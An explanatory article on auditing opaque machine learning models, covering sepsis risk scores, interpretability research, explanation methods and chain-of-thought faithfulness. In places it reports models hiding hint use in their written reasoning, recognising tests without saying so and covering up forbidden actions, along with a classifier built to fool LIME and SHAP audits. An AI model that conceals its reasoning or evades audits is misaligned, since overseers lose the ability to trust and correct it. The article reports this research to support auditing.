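# Black-box machine learning models and the access needed to audit them in health care, policing and chatbots

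## What makes a model a black box, and what an audit is

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to past examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. In hospitals, models estimate which patients are likely to become seriously ill. In policing and the courts, they forecast where crime will happen or who will reoffend, and they match faces to photographs. In chatbots, they produce the replies. A model is a black box to anyone who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot trace the outputs to understandable reasons. Researchers call this opacity. It matters because people act on the outputs, as when a nurse sees one patient before another or a judge refuses bail. Outsiders try to audit opaque models to find out whether they work, and there is a long-running dispute over how much of the model, and of the company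 around it, they need to see.

### From data to a score or a text

Training starts with a formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights, and a set of examples. For a hospital model, the examples are records of past patients, each listing the patient's measurements and whether the patient later developed a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The training program computes a prediction for each patient, measures how far the predictions are from what happened, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling.

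Logistic regression is one of the simplest formulas in wide use. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a sum *z*, and turns the sum into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose a sepsis model has a constant of −3 and weights of 1 for fever and 1 for a racing heart. A patient with neither sign gets *z* = −3 and a probability of about 5 per cent; a patient with both gets *z* = −1 and about 27 per cent. Anyone who has the formula can see exactly why the second patient scored higher.

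A neural network chains many such sums together. Each unit, or neuron, adds up weighted numbers from the units before it, applies a simple curve or cut-off to the total and passes on the result, called its activation. A language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, breaks a prompt into short pieces of text, runs them through its layers and produces a probability for every piece that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The largest language models have trillions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a simple concept such as "fever".

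Risk scores in health care and policing often add up weighted facts about a person, much as the invented sepsis model does, so many models in these fields are not neural networks. The main exceptions are models that recognize faces or read medical scans.

### Secrecy and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traces opacity to three sources. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company hides its model to protect a trade advantage or to stop people from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code and publishing it would not help them. The third is the model's scale and complexity, which can prevent even an expert with full access from understanding it, because the calculation a model learns in training need not resemble how a person would reason.

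Secrecy and complexity can occur separately. Epic Systems, whose software many hospitals use to keep patient records, sold American hospitals a sepsis model whose first version was secret but fairly simple. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) report in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* that the company fitted the model to data from three health systems, using demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. The model's output was a whole number from 0 to 100 that stood for the estimated probability of sepsis. It used penalised logistic regression, which is the formula above with a penalty for large weights during training, so that the weights of unhelpful inputs shrink towards zero. A statistics student could follow this method line by line, but the model was proprietary, so researchers and patients outside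 Epic's customer base could not see its weights.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's earlier sepsis model, and that more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025. By then 731 hospitals had moved to its successor, which Epic released in 2022. The successor uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. It is harder to interpret than a regression, but it is not a neural network.

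Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight language model, whether or not its training data and code are public. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models that are at least partly open. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, record every activation and retrain it. Yet Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability researchers publish, says of modern language models in general that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Cammarata is more hopeful, and argues as a working hypothesis in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Even so, knowing what most neurons respond to is not enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer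 to a question.

Disclosure therefore reduces opacity much more for Epic's first model than for a language model. Had Epic published the weights, readers with some knowledge of statistics could have understood most of the model in an afternoon. Most commercial chatbots are both secret and complex, and publishing a language model's weights removes the secrecy but not the complexity. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, also points out that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and that others can retrain a model to get round its safeguards.

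People can't tell whether a model's predictions are accurate just by reading its formula, even when the formula is clear. Wong and colleagues say the first Epic model may have performed poorly outside the company's own tests partly because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model's predictions partly repeated what the doctors suspected. Anyone with the formula could have spotted that input, but measuring its effect requires patient records.

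### Who audits

Broadly defined, an audit is a structured check of a model or its use against a stated standard, by someone other than the people who built it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes audits as measuring performance against expected behaviour. That expectation may come from a law, a contract or the seller's own advertising. Two auditors with different standards can reach opposite verdicts on the same data, as happened with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica and the score's developer applied different definitions of fairness, and each found support for its own side.

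Some writers define "audit" more strictly. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word for checks in which the auditor has formal access and delivers a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition of an audit for companies at the leading edge of AI. Raji and colleagues note that investigations by journalists, academics and non-profit organisations do not conventionally count as audits, though they credit these investigators with some of the most striking discoveries of bias and harm. A definition that excluded such investigations would leave out much of the best evidence. It would also prejudge how much an outsider can find without permission, which should be settled by results.

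Auditors are usually labelled first-, second- or third-party, but these labels can be misleading because their definitions vary. Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues class that as a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a third party as having no contract with the developer, which would make the same assessment second-party. It is clearer to classify auditors by who gave them access.

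Internal auditors work for the company but not on the team that built the model. They can see nearly everything, but their employer decides what becomes public. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Contracted auditors see what their contract allows, and the client can still influence how the findings are presented. When the consultancy ORCAA audited the hiring-software company HireVue, publication went through HireVue, and conflicting accounts of the findings followed. Uninvited auditors have no client, but they usually have no more access than the general public.

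Regulators do not fit this scheme neatly, because the law can give them access that a company would otherwise refuse. Even with that access, they may not examine a model closely. According to Raji and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical AI. Individual studies can also be hard to classify. Of the nine people who wrote up the early test of Epic's model in Colorado, eight worked for Colorado institutions and one worked for Epic.

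### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes three levels of access from software testing and adds a fourth, called outside-the-box access.

| Access | What the auditor has | One thing it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Send the same medical question twice, changing only the patient's sex, and compare the answers |
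| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Search for a prompt that triggers a harmful answer by watching the probability of that answer rise |
| White-box | Full access to weights and activations, so that the auditor can inspect, run and retrain the model | Retrain the model briefly to find out whether a dangerous ability lies dormant in it |
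| Outside-the-box | Material around the model: training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results, staff | Trace a fault to the data or the design decision that caused it |

That paper's title states one side of a dispute. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, which is a weaker claim than saying that black-box access is enough.

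Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in both. Outside-the-box access is independent of these levels. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access but may know nothing about its training data, and a government inspector might read every internal memo without having access to the weights. Outside-the-box access can range from a model card (a short published fact sheet) to full records of training and testing. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), a US government document, adds that evaluators may need to know how a company makes decisions about design, testing and release, and what controls it has in place.

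Other writers define these levels of access differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count training data as part of white-box access and logs as part of grey-box access, so "grey-box audit" is unclear unless the auditor lists what was available. Their worked example shows why the list matters. A financial firm deploys an AI assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and the documents the assistant consulted, but cannot inspect the model itself. The model's developer can test whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs and reaches the least certain conclusion of the three.

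In practice, more independent auditors tend to get less access. Vadlamani and colleagues pair internal teams with white-box access, trusted outside firms with grey-box access, and external researchers and civil society with black-box access. Open-weight models are an exception, because even an auditor the developer didn't invite has the same weights as the developer.

None of these levels includes outcome data, the records of what happened to the people a model scored. A hospital has such records because it treated the patients. It can compare them with the model's scores to work out how often the model was wrong, without seeing its weights. For a chatbot, usually nobody knows what happened to the person who took its advice. Auditors using outcome data also need a rule for what counts as a case. In Colorado, Bennett and colleagues used the diagnosis codes on hospital records and found sepsis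 in 18 per cent of hospital stays. Wong and colleagues used clinical signs of infection and organ failure, included people seen only in the emergency department, and found sepsis in about 3 per cent of visits.

### Counting a model's mistakes

A score becomes an alert when someone picks a threshold and the model flags everyone above it. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each hospital system so that Epic's second model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, which took a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Scaled to 1,000 patients, with each visit counted as one patient and the numbers rounded, the Michigan results look like this:

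| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 25 of 41, or 61 per cent after the rounding. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 25 of 188, or 13 per cent. A nurse who answers the alerts therefore finds sepsis about once in every seven or eight. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags, here 163 of 959, or 17 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model sorts correctly, is close to useless here because the model gets 821 of the 1,000 right, while a rule that never flagged anybody would get 959.

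PPV depends on how common the condition is. If 82 patients in the thousand had sepsis instead of 41, the same model, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, would flag 50 patients with sepsis and 156 without it. Its PPV would rise to 24 per cent. A PPV measured at one hospital therefore cannot be assumed to hold at another.

AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen person without the condition. The table contains 41 × 959 = 39,319 such pairs, and AUROC is the share that the model puts in the right order, with ties counting half. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The Michigan figure of 0.82 sounds respectable, but the PPV was 13 per cent. For this reason, *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for the condition, also calls for sensitivity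 and PPV at realistic alert thresholds. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first Epic model with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. At 0.47, a hospital would have ranked its patients slightly better by reversing the scores.

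## Why the behaviour of neural networks is hard to explain

Outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model gave very different results at different hospitals, although a statistician could have read the model's whole formula. Results also vary this way for neural networks, whose formulas nobody can read in that way. Researchers have tried examining the networks' internal parts, attaching separate programs that generate explanations, and reading the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. So far, none of these methods gives an auditor a dependable account of why a network produced a particular output.

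### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A training program looks for weights that fit the examples, and usually many different sets of weights fit about equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification.

Even the invented sepsis model, with its constant of −3 and its weights for fever and a racing heart, can fit the same records with different weights. Suppose that at the training hospital every patient with a fever also had a racing heart, and vice versa. Weights of 1 and 1 then fit the records as well as 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. All three versions give a sepsis risk of 27 per cent for a patient with both signs and 5 per cent for a patient with neither, so testing them on that hospital's patients would reveal no difference. But for a patient at another hospital who has a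 racing heart and no fever, having taken paracetamol, the first version gives 12 per cent, the second 5 and the third 27.

Neural networks have far more weights than simpler models, which leaves far more room for models with the same test score to behave differently on new data. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting numbers. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers found similar variation in models for skin conditions, patient records and text. The size of the variation depends on the stress test chosen, so the study does not give a general failure rate. It shows that a developer can choose between two networks by their test scores without knowing that one will do worse in a clinic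 with different equipment. An auditor with black-box access and the right images can discover this difference, but has to look inside the networks to find out why it occurs.

### More concepts than neurons

Neural networks often use a distributed representation, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This makes them harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one concept. A layer of two neurons produces two activations, which mark a point on a plane. Researchers use the word "feature" for a concept that the network represents, and they think of each feature as a direction on that plane. The same idea applies to a layer of hundreds of neurons, but in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

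Two neurons have room for two features at right angles, which do not affect each other at all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, stored as arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

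- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To store a set of active features, the network adds up their arrows. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored point by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the two products. It then sets any negative result to zero, an operation called a ReLU.

| Active features | Stored point | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the cut at zero |
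|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly. Two active at once are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is active half the time, more than half do. Superposition therefore suits features that are rare, or "sparse". Most things a language model might represent are rare; few sentences, for example, mention any given person.

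The cut at zero is essential. For equally important features, Elhage and colleagues describe the error of a network without it roughly as

error = Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the arrow for feature *i*. The first sum penalises features that the network fails to store, and the second penalises interference between features. For the three arrows above, the first sum is 0. The second has six terms (each pair counts in both directions) of 0.25 each, so the total is 1.5. Dropping one feature and storing the other two at right angles costs only 1, so the network does better to drop it. With the cut, and one feature active at a time, the interference is all negative and disappears. The triangle then costs 0 and dropping a feature still costs 1.

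Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely active. They gave a two-dimensional network five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold many more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

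In the triangle, the first neuron reacts to all three features and the second reacts to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. This makes the network hard to interpret, because neither neuron means anything by itself. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They found many in real networks, and for several years superposition was the leading explanation. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones.

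### The 2026 argument over single neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who helped introduce the idea of superposition, argued that the field had misread its best examples. The most famous was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

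For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages, which a strict reader could count as a second job.

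Some later work supports the claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas most earlier work looked at what makes the neuron fire. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for an unrelated password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read those contributions with the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into concepts. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that the original J-lens averages over some very noisy positions in the text, and offers a version that discards most of the noise.

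The critics mostly object to how much Cammarata infers from readable neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models is understood. Cammarata's 90 per cent refers to neurons that someone can label, while Hilton's figure refers to the workings of the whole model, so the two conflict less directly than they seem to.

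Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one Qwen model, they switched off all but the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that were in use, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and counted the neurons each model needed for each piece of text. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron had a clear label, a full account of one predicted word would get longer as models grow.

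### Tracing a single answer

Circuit tracing is the most developed attempt to produce such an account. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where the researchers worked. Because they took superposition to be a real obstacle to reading the model's neurons directly, they trained a replacement model with 30 million features, few of which are active at once, to imitate the neurons. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the answer, removed the weak links, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

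When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph of the replacement model contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to lead to "Austin". It also contained a more direct path. This did not prove that Claude worked the same way, so the researchers intervened in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made it name other state capitals. Suppressing the "Texas" features and switching on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland made it answer "Sacramento".

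In a second case, the researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to pick the rhyme when it got to the end of the line. Interfering with these features at the line break changed the ending, but the same interference at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

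The interventions changed the real model's output in the way the graph predicted, which is strong evidence for the prompts concerned but much weaker evidence for other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The replacement model leaves gaps, which appear in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another, without explaining them. An auditor who wants to know why a chatbot gave a particular patient dangerous advice would therefore be unlikely to get a full answer this way. The auditor would also need white-box access, which for Claude only Anthropic can grant.

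The large laboratories have since changed what they look for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe their Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar move at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey argues mainly that this work is urgent, because models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

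### Explanations from a separate method

Long before circuit tracing, researchers had less demanding post-hoc methods for explaining a single output. These methods leave the model unchanged and explain an output after the model produces it, usually by listing the inputs that mattered most.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain one patient's score, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record and collects the model's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily, and presents the largest weights as the explanation. LIME needs only black-box access. The weighted sum approximates the model near one patient and may be badly wrong for another.

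SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. In the invented sepsis model with weights of 1 and 1, a patient with both fever and a racing heart gets about 27 per cent, some 22 points more than a patient with neither. Whichever sign is added first contributes 7 points and the second contributes 15, so SHAP averages over the two orders and credits each sign with 11. With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software samples them, and it fills in the inputs not yet added with values from other people's records.

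Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The basic version, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman described in 2013, calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. This calculation requires the network's weights. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over part of a lung naturally assumes that it marks what the network detected.

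In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network learned should change as that learning is erased. Maps from the basic gradient method and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the upper layers became random, and they still looked convincing. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn, and some methods still produced much the same maps as they did with the correct labels. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any learning. Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency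 Maps* (2021) that some of these results reflected the choice of images and tasks. Even passing the test doesn't show that a map is a reliable explanation, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers built to deceive these two explanation methods. One of them predicted reoffending from race alone. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial records, which often combine ages, charges and criminal histories that rarely occur together. The researchers trained a detector to recognise such records, so that the classifier could use race when a record looked real and a harmless, irrelevant input when it looked artificial. LIME then ranked the harmless input as the most important one. SHAP was harder to fool, though the attack often worked on it too. The result matters to auditors even if no vendor has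 done this, because an explanation method that relies on made-up inputs describes the model's behaviour on those inputs, and a company that knows which method the auditor will use can prepare for it. A table of the classifier's decisions on real defendants, by race, would have revealed its use of race.

LIME and SHAP remain in common use, but theoretical work has given further reason not to take their scores at face value. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for model types as flexible as neural networks, a family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing on some basic questions, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. An auditor with black-box access can often answer that question directly by changing the input and observing the output.

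### Reasoning that a language model writes out

Many chatbots write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is in plain English and requires no special tools to read, but a model can write a sensible argument for an answer that it reached in some other way. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning. They altered the reasoning, for example by adding mistakes or rewording it, and then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake, the model probably didn't rely on the reasoning to reach it. Models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. On most tasks, the reasoning of larger,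 more capable models was less faithful.

Those models predate the current "reasoning models", which developers train to work through problems at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 per cent. Rates were lower on the harder of two sets of questions. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test settings their reasoning mentioned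 the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

According to the survey of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on how the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning interact, so such a rate should not be quoted as a fixed property of a model. Comparisons between types of model are more consistent. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models described the influence of a cue much more reliably than ordinary models did, though this study also used artificial tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also looks for cases where a model gives incompatible answers to a pair of questions and argues fluently for both. Reasoning models did better there too, but they were still not entirely faithful.

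Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer works poorly. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's private reasoning. The share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that included the expected item fell from 99.7 per cent to 26.4 per cent after insertions with extreme reasons, and to 43.6 per cent after insertions with plausible ones. The model disclosed the inserted reasoning as the cause 5.1 per cent of the time for the extreme reasons, which an auditor would most want to know about, and 35.3 per cent of the time for the plausible ones.

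Written reasoning appears to be becoming less useful for this purpose. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has responded by reading activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Descriptions that lose too much information lead to poor reconstructions, so training pushes the first copy towards informative text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its written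 output did not mention this. The training does not reward descriptions for being true, and the researchers checked these cases by other means. The descriptions are themselves post-hoc explanations, and people may trust them too much because they are fluent.

### Simpler models or better testing

If explanations of opaque models are this unreliable, one option is to stop using opaque models where the stakes are high. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in about one case in ten, and a defendant or patient cannot tell whether theirs is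 one of those cases.

Rudin also argues that a model people can read need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, diagnoses or previous arrests. One example is a set of three rules that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary score used in courts. Underspecification helps to explain this, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is fairly likely to be among them. Rudin complains that companies have little reason to look for it, since they cannot easily sell such a short set of rules.

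The argument for readable models is strong for risk scores and much weaker for images and text. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, which makes them easier to follow, but no readable model can do what a chatbot does. A simple model can also be wrong, as Epic's first sepsis model showed. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a broader objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had evidence that it worked. On London's view, insisting on an intelligible mechanism can lead to deaths if a less intelligible model is more accurate. Rudin can accept this, since the demand is for a readable model only where one performs equally well. How often one does is still disputed,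 and finding out requires trying to build the simple model in each case.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations but propose a different remedy. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) gives the example of a heat map laid over a chest X-ray, which may show that a region of the lung influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but not whether the network responded to fluid in the lung, the edge of the heart or some quirk of the image. The doctor has to guess the reason, and is likely to assume it was a medically sound one. They conclude that explanations cannot reassure anyone about a single patient's result, and that hospitals should rely on thorough testing in many places and on different groups of patients, with randomised trials where possible. They still think explanations can help developers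 and auditors look for faults across many cases. A later section covers controlled trials with clinicians, which bear directly on this.

Validation covers only the conditions somebody thought to test. Networks with equal scores can perform differently when the camera changes, and a hospital cannot test a network this year on scanners it will buy next year. Validation can also reveal a failure without revealing its cause. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) studied networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Testing them on images from other hospitals, as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, showed a sharp drop in performance. Saliency maps and a technique that altered the images then pointed to some of the causes, including text markers that technicians had placed at the edges of the film. The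 researchers needed labelled X-rays from elsewhere to find the failure and access to the networks themselves to trace it to the markers.

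## The argument that many outside researchers make models safer and fairer

Developers test a model for the faults they think of. The COVID-19 networks looked nearly perfect until DeGrave and colleagues tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Many researchers conclude from cases like this that a model will be safer and fairer if more people outside the company can examine it.

The argument is that outside researchers look for different faults than the developer's staff do, because their training and incentives differ. A radiologist might ask whether a model works on images from an unusual scanner, a civil rights group compares error rates by race, and a rival scientist can make a career by showing that a famous result is wrong. When developers publish their methods and data, others can repeat the work to check the result. Publicity then gives developers a reason to repair the faults outsiders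 find, as some makers of face-analysis software did after the Gender Shades audit, which a later section describes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds, on fairness, that developers often employ few people from the groups their models are most likely to harm, and that people from those groups noticed problems with earlier digital technologies that the developers had missed.

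Each step of this argument can fail. People may have access to a model and not examine it. They may repeat a study and learn little about the model that hospitals use. A developer may repair its own copy of a model while thousands of other copies stay unchanged.

### Ciphers and open-source software

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle, and distrust any system whose safety depends on nobody knowing how it works. The principle suits ciphers because only a short key has to stay secret, and users can change the key if it leaks. A chatbot has no such key, because many of its safeguards are in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and anyone who has the weights can retrain them. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to doubt a company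 that relies on secrecy to keep its model safe, but it does not show that publishing the model would be harmless.

The claim that having many researchers helps comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied how volunteers built the Linux operating system, wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In his fuller version, a large enough group of testers and programmers will quickly identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to one of them. The software engineering writer Robert Glass called this a fallacy and complained that nobody had produced evidence for it.

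### The arithmetic of many reviewers

Suppose a model has a fault, and each of 50 reviewers independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Each reviewer has a 95 per cent chance of missing it, so the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. The chance that at least one reviewer finds it is therefore about 92 per cent. With ten reviewers, it is about 40 per cent.

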